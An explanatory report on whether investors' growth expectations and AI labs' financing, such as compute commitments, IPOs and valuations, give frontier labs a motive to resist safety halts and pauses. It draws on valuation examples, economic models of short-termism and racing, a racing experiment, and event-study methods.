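# Capital markets and AI safety restrictions: whether investors' growth expectations make labs resist halts and pauses

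## How AI labs are financed and what a safety restriction is

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current ability. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and several Chinese companies also train large models. Training takes enormous amounts of computing power ("compute"), and labs have paid for much of it with investors' money. Those investors are buying a share of future revenue, and the revenue they expect depends on capability growth, the improvement of a lab's models over time.

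A safety restriction is any limit on training, releasing or selling a model that a government imposes, or a lab adopts, to reduce risk. It may take a product off the market temporarily or delay the next model. Either way, it interferes with the growth that investors have paid for, which gives a lab that depends on them a financial motive to resist. The strength of that motive depends first on how much the lab needs the money.

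### From investors to models and back

A lab has to rent or buy chips and train a model before it can sell access to it, often charging by usage. It also has to book the chips long before it needs them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) recounts remarks that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. He said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. It loses customers to competitors if it books too little and may not have the revenue to pay if it books too much. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand falls short.

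In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving its models to customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A halt to sales would cut off revenue at once. A halt to training would leave current revenue intact, but the lab would keep paying for research chips that it could not fully use.

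Until recently, sales did not cover these costs. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on infrastructure (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Investors made up the difference and also paid for expansion. In May 2026, the company raised $65 billion privately at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). According to the announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investor that helped lead the round, the money would fund safety research, more compute, and products and partnerships.

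Several of the investors are also suppliers. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud service over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Amazon also provides a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers compute, according to the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors. When Anthropic went public in November, it separately sold $26.0 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which make chips or run data centers.

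These companies gain from a lab's growth through both their shares and their sales to the lab, and a long restriction would put both at risk. The shares they bought in November carry no votes, so if they wanted to press a lab to keep going, they would more likely use their supply contracts.

### Who has sold shares to the public

A listed company has a share price every trading day and must publish its accounts. Outsiders learn a private lab's value only occasionally, usually when it sells new shares. A private company becomes listed through an initial public offering, or IPO. Before an IPO in the United States, the company files a prospectus, called Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. It can submit a draft confidentially first. A lab at that stage, still private but preparing to list, is a pre-IPO lab.

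Anthropic announced its confidential draft on June 1, 2026, and published the prospectus on October 26. Its shares were offered at $83 and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest IPO in history. That widely quoted figure excludes the extra shares that the banks running the sale later bought under their option. Anthropic put the final total at $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Adding the suppliers' $26.0 billion brings the total to $119.5 billion.

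Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). That is roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only for buyers who expect much more growth. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of his AI business, went public in June. It raised $75 billion at first, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to buy more shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for many years and can pay for much of their AI work with profits from older businesses. Two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax,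 listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Investors' views on AI are hard to infer from these companies' share prices. Alphabet's shares may fall because of its advertising business, and SpaceX's because of its rocket business. Anthropic's share price almost entirely reflects frontier AI, but it dates only from November 19, so it can't be used to measure how the stock market reacted to earlier restrictions.

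OpenAI is still private. On June 8 it announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1 but had not decided when to list, because some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). It did not say which things. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing in 2026. He told *Fortune* that the company had work to do on safety and alignment (making models reliably act as their developers intend) and on how industry and governments could cooperate, and he called the present an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). The company now plans to list in 2027.

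This may be an admission by Altman that public shareholders would get in the way of safety work, but price could also explain the delay. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported in June that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, when OpenAI's last one was $852 billion. Both motives may have played a part, and we can't tell from the date of a listing which mattered more. According to Stan, Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, so a shortage of buyers seems an unlikely cause.

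### How much Anthropic needs its investors

Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Tully puts the amount on hand at $122 billion, counting cash and short-term investments. On either count, Anthropic had used little of what investors gave it. At the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

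Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and about $3.45 billion remained after capital spending. The reported net loss of about $80 billion for the same period came mostly from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. The value of the notes rose with the company's value, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss although no money left the company.

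In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute bought years ahead.

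Buying computing capacity years ahead is cheaper, but Anthropic must pay for much of that capacity whether or not it needs it. These contracts, called compute commitments, totaled $900.9 billion in the amended prospectus of November 10, including leases and some supporting infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest spread from 2031 to 2045.

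Some of these commitments are easier to cancel than others. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value, or about $441 billion. Its contract with SpaceX, a rival lab that also rents capacity to Anthropic, is more flexible. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital.

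Customers have promised Anthropic far less in return. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. According to Kahn, the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of June. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

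At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line, and the November sales added $117.6 billion. The total is about $264 billion, before subtracting fees and any spending since. Without new money, the company would have more than three times the commitments due in the first year, but only a little over half of those due by the end of 2030.

The $1.5 trillion valuation is therefore a poor guide to how much Anthropic depends on investors. On these figures, the company could get through a halt of several months without raising capital, which most companies its age could not do. But its reserves cannot cover its whole plan, and Williams estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its spending. For now, Anthropic needs growth more than it needs investors. If growth falls short, it would have to go back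 to investors just when its shares were worth less.

OpenAI may be in a weaker or stronger position than Anthropic, but its accounts are not public because it filed confidentially. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at the $852 billion valuation, according to the website Your AI Reference (2026), so its access to capital is of the same order as Anthropic's. The nearest comparable figure for compute is an old one from November 2025, when Altman wrote that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Outsiders don't know OpenAI's cash balance or cash flow, so they cannot repeat the calculation that Anthropic's prospectus makes possible.

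### Four kinds of restriction

Restrictions differ in who imposes them and whom they bind, and the answers largely settle what a lab stands to lose.

| Restriction | Who imposes it | Whom it binds | What rivals can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-ordered halt | A government | Usually one lab, or one of its models | Carry on training and selling |
| A lab's own pause | The lab | Itself | Carry on training and selling |
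| Coordinated slowdown | Governments, or the labs by agreement | All leading labs at once | Very little, if the rule holds |
| Review before release | A government, or evaluators it appoints | Every lab covered by the rule, one model at a time | Sell the models that have already passed |

A government-ordered halt can be the most abrupt restriction. When a government orders a deployment halt, which withdraws or blocks a model that customers use or are about to use, the lab loses sales immediately and cannot choose the date. The US government issued an order of this general kind against Anthropic in June 2026.

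A lab that pauses voluntarily chooses what to stop and when. It can suspend training for two weeks and keep selling all its existing products. The cost comes later, when a model is delayed, and may be too small for investors to notice. A lab can also commit to restrictions in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal safety rulebook, sets conditions that trigger additional precautions, and the company has told investors that it may soon meet one of those conditions.

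A coordinated slowdown holds back the whole field, so no lab loses ground to another, though all of them may earn less than investors had hoped. Anthropic appears to care a great deal about whether a slowdown is coordinated. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will not slow the growth of capabilities unless the rest of the industry does too. Fear of losing customers and investors would explain that position, but so would a sincere belief that one lab slowing down alone makes nobody safer because the others would go ahead. The position is therefore weak evidence of investor pressure.

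Review before release works more like the approval of a new drug. The lab can keep training models and selling existing products, but it must wait for a decision before releasing each new model. If the wait has a fixed length, the lab can plan for it and explain it to shareholders in advance. An open-ended review is harder to plan for, and if the reviewer refuses approval, the review becomes a halt.

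Each kind of restriction raises two separate questions. The first is how much less (or more) investors will pay for a lab's shares once they learn of the restriction. The second is whether that change in price leads the lab to delay a pause, lobby against a rule or release a model sooner than it otherwise would. A large fall in the share price may change nothing at a company with enough cash for years and founders who control the vote. And a lab whose managers think a rule is bad may fight it even if investors hardly noticed it.

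## Theory: why investors' growth expectations make a halt costly

A share is a claim on the cash that a company will generate. Investors estimate that cash year by year and discount it, counting a dollar due later as worth less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 12% a year, $112 due in a year is worth $100 now. The discounted amounts add up to the value of the company's operations. Subtracting what the company owes gives the value of its shares.

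Most of the cash that would justify a frontier lab's valuation is many years away. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated how much revenue Anthropic would need to justify the $965 billion valuation private investors gave it in May 2026. If investors discount at 15% and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash, Anthropic needs about $1.47 trillion of revenue in the tenth year. If they discount at 10% and 40% of revenue becomes free cash, it needs $386 billion. Under the first set of assumptions, about three quarters of the value comes from cash that arrives after year ten. Doubling the starting revenue reduced the revenue required in year ten by only 2% to 3%.

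The sales a lab misses during a halt are therefore a very small part of what its investors have paid for. A halt seriously damages the share price only if investors lower their expectations for the years after it.

### The cost of a three-month delay

Suppose a hypothetical lab's operations are worth $1,500 billion, its investors discount at 12% a year, and a halt delays all of its future cash by three months. The delay divides the value of the operations by 1.12^(1/4), or about 1.029, which lowers it to $1,458 billion, a fall of 2.8%. The lab's growth rate does not affect this calculation, because the lab still earns the same dollars three months later.

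If a lab's new model would have led the market for a year before a rival overtook it, a three-month delay permanently cuts the lab's time in the lead by a quarter.

If rivals keep selling during the halt and permanently take 10% of the lab's future business, the lab's operations are worth 90% of $1,458 billion, or $1,312 billion. That is 12.5% less than before the halt.

Finally, suppose the lab has signed contracts that oblige it to make payments worth $300 billion today, on fixed dates, whatever its revenue. Subtracting these from the $1,500 billion value of its operations leaves shares worth $1,200 billion before the halt. The halt reduces the shares' value to $1,012 billion. This 15.6% fall is larger than the percentage fall in the value of the operations, because the lab still owes its suppliers the same amount and shareholders bear the whole loss.

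| Assumption | Value of operations | Fall | Value of shares | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | $1,500bn | – | $1,200bn | – |
| Three-month delay only | $1,458bn | 2.8% | $1,158bn | 3.5% |
| Delay, and rivals take 10% of business | $1,312bn | 12.5% | $1,012bn | 15.6% |
| Delay, and rivals take 20% of business | $1,166bn | 22.2% | $866bn | 27.8% |

The result depends mostly on how much business the lab loses. Doubling that loss nearly doubles the fall in the share price, whereas raising the discount rate from 12% to 20% increases the cost of the delay only from 2.8% to 4.5%. Nobody knows how large the loss of business would be. A lab whose customers can switch to a similar model in an afternoon might lose far more than 10%, while a lab that delays a model nobody has seen yet might lose almost nothing.

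The example also leaves out any change in investors' growth expectations after the halt. A standard shortcut for valuing a company whose cash flow grows at a steady rate forever is to divide next year's cash flow by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. At a 12% discount rate, cutting expected growth from 6% to 5% lowers the value by 14.3%, which is more than the combined loss from the delay and the lost customers. A short halt that investors take as a sign of tighter rules to come can therefore reduce a lab's value more than a longer one that they regard as a one-off.

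### Financing terms that reward speed

Real contracts can be larger than the $300 billion in the example, since Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion of the compute commitments that Tully examined. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper about control over the pace of AI, describes the money behind such contracts as capital that "bets on speed." The bet pays off only if revenue grows fast enough to cover the contracts.

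The contracts strain the lab's finances most during a deployment halt, because the revenue that pays for them stops. During a training pause, the lab can move chips from research to serving customers, and if customers want more capacity than it can supply, it immediately earns money from those chips.

Some investors hold back part of their money until a lab meets a condition. When SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in 2025 to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, it kept the right to cut the sum to $20 billion unless OpenAI completed its corporate restructuring by the end of the year. Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic is conditional on the delivery of compute. Such conditions can make a short delay very expensive, since a lab that misses a deadline by a week may lose all the money that depends on it. But neither condition requires the lab to release a more capable model, so these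 deals don't show that investors pay for speed at the expense of safety.

A lower share price also means that a lab has to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money, about 18.5% more after a 15.6% fall. This matters most to a pre-IPO lab, which sells a large block of shares at a single price. The fall hurts staff too, because labs pay them partly in shares. Employees with most of their savings in one company have a personal reason to dislike anything that lowers its value, and a rival that has not halted can offer them shares that are still rising.

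*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports researchers' predictions, gathered in interviews, about whether labs would release models capable of automating AI research or keep them for internal use. The most common reason for expecting a public release, given in ten interviews, was labs' dependence on investors and revenue. Some researchers added that a lab inside a large technology company could hold a model back more easily, or that a lab might sell a weaker version and keep the best one.

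*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) goes further and argues that managers of loss-making labs probably put short-term revenue ahead of long-term safety because they are trying to survive. That argument applies less well to Anthropic now that its operations bring in more cash than they use.

### Stein's model of short-termism

A company in no danger of running out of money may still neglect long-term work to please investors. Economists call this short-termism, which means giving up long-run value to raise current results or the share price. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may do this even when sensible investors see through it and managers gain nothing from it.

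In the model, a company's earnings have a permanent part and a temporary part, and investors see only the total. High earnings this year lead them to expect high earnings in later years, so an extra dollar of profit now can add much more than a dollar to the value of the shares. Managers can produce that dollar by skipping an investment that would have paid off later. Investors cannot see how much investment managers skip, but they know it happens and mark down reported earnings to allow for it.

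If a manager stopped inflating earnings, investors would still mark them down and take the company for weaker than it was. Managers therefore keep inflating earnings even though this fools nobody, and the company ends up worth less than it could be. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off.

The size of the distortion follows from a formula. Let *r* be the discount rate, *s* the share of their stock that managers sell at today's price, and *a* the weight that investors give to this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. Managers skip hidden investments until the return they are giving up on the next one, plus one, equals

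(1 + *r*) / (1 − *s*) × (1 + *s* × *a* / *r*).

If managers sell no shares, *s* is zero and the expression equals 1 + *r*, so they make every investment that returns more than the discount rate, as shareholders would want. With illustrative values of 12% for *r*, 10% for *s* and 0.2 for *a*, the expression equals 1.45. Managers then skip any hidden investment that returns less than 45%, even though shareholders would gain from anything above 12%.

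Stein's model applies to safety spending only if investors cannot see the cuts. They cannot easily see whether a lab tested a model for six weeks or two, or how much computing power its safety researchers got, but they can see a deployment halt on the day it happens. Stein's model therefore better explains how safety work might quietly shrink than why a lab would fight a public order.

The theory applies only if the lab's leaders also care about today's share price. Stein lists several reasons why managers might: they plan to sell shares, their pay depends on the price, they fear a takeover, or the company needs to issue new stock. A company with large reserves has less need to issue stock, so Anthropic should face less of this pressure now than it did before its IPO, and OpenAI may face more as its own listing approaches.

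The last requirement is that investors treat current results as a guide to the future. Stein doubted that they do this for start-ups, whose success may depend on a product that does not exist yet. According to a money manager, analysts of such companies joked that they didn't worry about current earnings until they turned positive. Investors in frontier labs may watch growth instead of earnings.

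*Growth vs. Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2004) extended the argument to that case. In its model, a manager divides effort between increasing sales and improving profit margins. Investors who believe that the company is pursuing growth judge the manager mainly by growth, so shifting effort to margins disappoints them and lowers the share price. A manager who cares about the share price therefore keeps pursuing growth after it has stopped being the best use of effort, then switches too abruptly. The model does not include safety, but the incentive to favor growth could be stronger when safety is the alternative, because better margins appear in the accounts and most safety work does not.

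Companies may also differ in how much they need to impress investors after bad news. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models managers who know that a setback is temporary and cut investment to raise earnings and show that the company is sound. The strongest companies don't make these cuts, because investors already have confidence in them. By the same logic, a mid-ranked lab might rush out a release after a halt, while the leading lab might take longer.

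Investors with short horizons do not necessarily discourage long-term investment. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader can profit from a long-term investment before it pays off, because the share price rises as soon as investors learn of it. This requires that investors hear about the investment and believe what they hear, so for safety spending it depends on whether outsiders can see what a lab spends.

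### Halting alone and halting with everyone else

In the valuation example, most of the damage came from rivals that kept going. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of labs' hurry comes from this rivalry. In the paper's model, three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A lab that reaches very advanced AI sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but its speed adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the value of all three.

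Gan calculates how much risk a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it, measuring risk as accumulated hazard, not as percentage points of probability. When one rule binds all three labs and aims at their joint profit, the threshold is 0.25%, which is the monthly discount rate. A lab deciding for itself requires 8.3%, about 33 times as much. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 arises because the lab counts only a third of the risk that its speed adds, and the contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5.

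The contest looks so large partly because Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The breakdown also depends on the discount rate, which is 3% a year here, far below the 12% in the valuation example. At 12%, with the other targets unchanged, discounting and the uncounted risk would account for about 3 of the 8.3 points and the contest for a little over 5. Investors' impatience would then explain more of the hurry than at 3%, but still less than the contest does.

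It is also uncertain how much of the danger comes from the contest between labs. In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if labs race and 6% under a common rule. The contest accounts for 91% of that gap if it is removed first, but 39% if each lab is first made to count all the risk it creates. The average of the two is 65%, which falls to 44% if the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%. Rivalry matters on all of these figures, but they don't show whether it is the larger cause.

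The same model gives a rough check on the assumption that a lab loses 10% of its business from a three-month halt. A lab that falls three months behind two equal rivals has a 28.5% chance of winning the prize, down from 33.3%. The prize makes up half of the industry's value, so the lab's expected value drops by about 7%. Replacing the 10% assumption with 7% reduces the loss in value of the operations in the example from 12.5% to 9.6%.

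A lab that slows down alone bears this cost for a limited gain in safety. If one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its research to the level that a rule binding all three would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve.

Labs might still slow down together without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety knowledge advances steadily in the background. When the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

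If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing is unstable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival does not. In between, each firm does best by copying what it expects the other to do. This middle range runs from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed at which safety advances, *α* measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* measures how much its rival's progress lowers them.

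With the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples (*g* = 0.5, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, and a risk of 0.9, which lies inside the middle range), two firms that start level and keep pace with safety are each worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.345 if they race. Shareholders of both would prefer the slowdown. But a leader that slows down while its rival races is worth only 0.340, so it does slightly better by racing too.

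In this model, investors affect firms' choices through the discount rate. When the risk grows with the gap between capability and safety, a higher discount rate favors racing, because the worst danger lies far ahead and impatient firms give it less weight. Secrecy also favors racing, because if rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases an AI model, the firm can build a lead before they respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside labs could reveal progress sooner, which would give a lab's shareholders more assurance that its rivals were slowing down too.

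### An experiment on racing

Models like these assume that firms weigh costs and benefits. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and had them play rival companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won a prize worth £2.

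The winner could lose all the money earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The 338 people in the final analysis chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Neither held up. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by about 2.4, but in the preregistered type of analysis the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The finding in the title, that falling behind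 encourages unsafe play, was significant in only one of the two most detailed versions.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether competition makes firms less safe, because it had no comparison group of players without rivals. The players also had no shareholders, customers or contracts, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI accident could harm people outside the company. The experiment does provide tentative evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking when the rules reward speed, even at considerable risk to themselves. That behavior keeps both firms racing in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

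### Why shareholders might gain from a restriction

In the valuation example, most of the fall in the share price comes from losing customers to rivals that kept going. A restriction on all labs removes that loss, so the shares fall by 3.5% instead of 15.6%. Labs could also save some of the money they spend competing with each other.

The savings alone are too small to make up the difference. Anthropic spent just under $5 billion a quarter on future models in the first half of 2026 and could not have canceled all of that, while a 2.8% fall on $1,500 billion is $42 billion. Higher margins could matter more, because without new models, labs could sell the existing ones for longer and would have less reason to cut prices. Fudenberg and Koh's formula supports this. If each firm's progress mostly takes profit from the other, racing earns the firms little as a group, so they give up little by slowing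 down. In that case *β* is close to *α*, and even a slight risk of disaster is enough to sustain a joint slowdown.

A private investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor gives a much gloomier estimate. It assumes that an international agency sharply limits AI development for two years from 2028, and that progress then resumes at half the speed it would have had without regulation. Frontier labs immediately lose 69% of their value. The growth expected after the pause matters more than the pause's length. The S&P 500 index of large US companies falls by 27.5% if the pause lasts one year and 29.6% if it lasts four. Bayesian Investor calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary," and the model assumes that investors will by then expect enormous growth from AI. The estimate is still a useful warning that a rule that binds every lab protects each one from its rivals but not from lower expectations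 for the whole industry.

Shareholders also lose if a lab causes a serious accident. Suppose a lab has a 20% chance of an accident that would make its operations worthless. If it halts alone, at a cost of 12.5% of the value of those operations, and we ignore fixed contracts, its owners benefit only if the halt cuts that chance to below 8.6%, which means removing more than half of the risk. If all labs halt and the cost is 2.8%, cutting the chance to 17.7% is enough. A fairly modest gain in safety can therefore justify a common halt on financial grounds alone. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

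Customers notice ordinary mistakes and may pay to avoid them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a lab that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Because each business wanted an advantage over the others, they generally spent more on safety than would have maximized the industry's profits. The lab gained from safer models through its fees, but it did not collect the full benefit, so it might spend too little on safety. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The result gives labs a commercial reason to make models reliable, but no reason to stop selling one that works well for customers and is dangerous in other hands.

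The broadest opposing argument is that investors who own shares in many companies may lose money when one lab rushes a release. A pension fund that holds shares in every large lab gains nothing when one takes customers from another. It also owns shares in banks, hospitals and power companies, which an AI accident might damage. Suppose rushing a release would add $20 billion to one lab's value, half of it taken from rivals, and cause $15 billion of expected damage to other companies. An investor who owns 1% of that lab and nothing else gains $200 million. A fund that owns 1% of every company gains $100 million from the half not taken from rivals but loses $150 million from the damage, leaving it $50 million worse off.

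Such a fund should want a rule close to Gan's common rule, which maximizes the labs' joint profit, but stricter, because Gan does not count losses outside the labs. A company may have similar interests. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a firm might rather see a rival win the race than suffer a disaster that damages the wider economy.

However, owning the whole market does not always make an investor cautious. The fund also gains when AI raises other companies' profits, and a pause would delay those gains. In Bayesian Investor's model, S&P 500 companies outside the AI sector lose 12% of their value when the pause begins, but regain nearly all of it within a year. Deaths and other harms that never reach a company's accounts do not count in the fund's calculation. A fund can also act on its interests only if it has some influence over the lab. Founders and employees,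 who may have more influence, usually have much of their wealth in that one company.

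## Event studies: the method and what it has found about AI rules

Share prices can be used to check estimates like those in the valuation example, where a common halt cost a lab's shareholders 3.5% and a lone halt cost them 15.6%. An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value by looking at how its share price moved around the time the news came out. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay 1997) explains that if investors are rational, prices reflect the effects of an event immediately, so a researcher does not have to wait years to see what it did to profits.

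### How an event study works

The researcher first measures how the share normally moves with the market by fitting a straight line through daily returns from a period before the news. The line gives alpha (α), the share's average daily return when the market does not move, and beta (β), how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. MacKinlay's worked example uses 250 trading days for this step. EventStudyTools' *event study application blueprint* cites research finding that anything above about 100 days gives similar results. Anthropic's shares will not have traded for 100 days until April 2027.

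The next step is to calculate the abnormal return, the part of the share's movement that the market does not explain:

AR = R − (α + βR<sub>m</sub>)

Here R is the share's return on a given day and R<sub>m</sub> is the market's. Suppose a lab's shares have an α of 0.05% and a β of 1.4. On a day of bad news, the market falls 1% and the shares fall 4%. The formula predicts a fall of 1.35%, so the abnormal return is −2.65%. The next day the market rises 0.5%, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.75%, but the shares fall 0.2%, for an abnormal return of −0.95%. The abnormal returns over this two-day event window add up to −3.6%.

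Finally, the researcher compares that total with the share's ordinary variation. If daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in normal times, two-day totals have one of about 2.8 points. A move of at least 3.6% in either direction would then occur in about one in five two-day periods without any special news. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the abnormal fall would have to reach about 5.5%. An event study of this lab would probably detect the 15.6% cost of halting alone, but it could easily miss the 3.5% cost of a common halt.

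Averaging over many events makes it possible to detect smaller effects. With 25 unrelated events at similar companies, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 0.6 percentage points, enough to detect an effect of a little over 1%. Averaging over many companies on the same day helps much less, because their shares move together for reasons unrelated to the news. Restrictions on frontier labs have been rare, so there are few to average. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic and the September call for a slowdown are each a single event, which makes chance hard to rule out.

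### From a price fall to the cost of a rule

Even a clear fall in the share price does not show how much a rule would cost a lab, because investors usually learn in one day only that the rule has become more or less likely. The fall is roughly the change in the rule's probability multiplied by the loss if it comes into force. A 3% fall could mean that a rule which would cut a lab's value by 30% has become 10 percentage points more likely. The same fall could also mean that a rule which would cut it by 5% has become 60 points more likely.

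When a government imposes a rule, part of the cost is already in the share price. For example, the lone halt lowers a lab's share price by 15.6% in total. If investors had put its probability at 20%, the shares fall by 12.9% when the order comes, compared with only 3.6% if they had put it at 80%, because most of the loss happened earlier.

For this reason, Langer and Lemoine say in *What Were the Odds?* that an event study gives only a lower bound on the full effect unless researchers know what probability investors gave the event beforehand. They recover that probability from the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Before the event, an option that is valuable only if the event happens trades at a fraction of its later value, and that fraction is the probability. They estimated that investors had given the actual outcome of the 2016 US election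 a 12% chance, so the reaction in share prices captured about 88% of the full effect.

*How Prediction Markets can Save Event Studies* (2011) proposes using prediction-market contracts that pay out if a given event happens, because their prices track its probability. If a contract that pays $1 when a rule passes rises from 20 to 30 cents while a lab's shares fall 3%, the implied loss from the rule is about 30%. Researchers can repeat this each time the odds change, so they have many small events to study instead of one. The method works only if people trade a contract on that particular rule.

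Investors may also learn more from the news than the rule itself. For example, if a government blocks a model because it considers the model dangerously capable, investors learn that the lab is technically ahead. That could offset part of the loss from the block, and researchers could not separate the two effects just by knowing how likely investors had thought the order was.

### Leaks, weekends and missing share prices

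Ekkayokkaya (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, says the event window should start when investors first learn the news and be as short as possible. Investors may learn of a regulation long before it takes effect. Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello (2026), in *Quantifying Deregulation and its Economic Effects*, used a language model to score about 611,000 *New York Times* articles for news of deregulation. Their index ran nearly a year ahead of a similar index they built from the US government's official register of rules. Share prices in the affected industries rose as soon as the news appeared. A researcher who studied only the day an AI law came into force might therefore find no change in share prices and wrongly conclude that investors did not care.

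When news of a rule leaks, some investors trade before the announcement, so the window needs to be longer. But a longer window also takes in more unrelated news, such as quarterly results or a change in interest rates. If a government acts on a Saturday, the first US share price to reflect it comes on Monday morning, and that price unavoidably reflects other news since Friday as well.

A larger problem is that Anthropic had no daily share price when the June order came, and OpenAI still has none. Researchers can look at listed companies that own part of a lab, but the effect on their share prices is small. If a company worth $2.5 trillion owns $100 billion of a lab's shares, a 15.6% fall in the lab's value lowers the company's by 0.6%, which is too small to distinguish from its ordinary daily movements. The company may also compete with the lab. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells a competing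 model, so a halt at Anthropic could reduce the value of Google's stake but also bring it customers.

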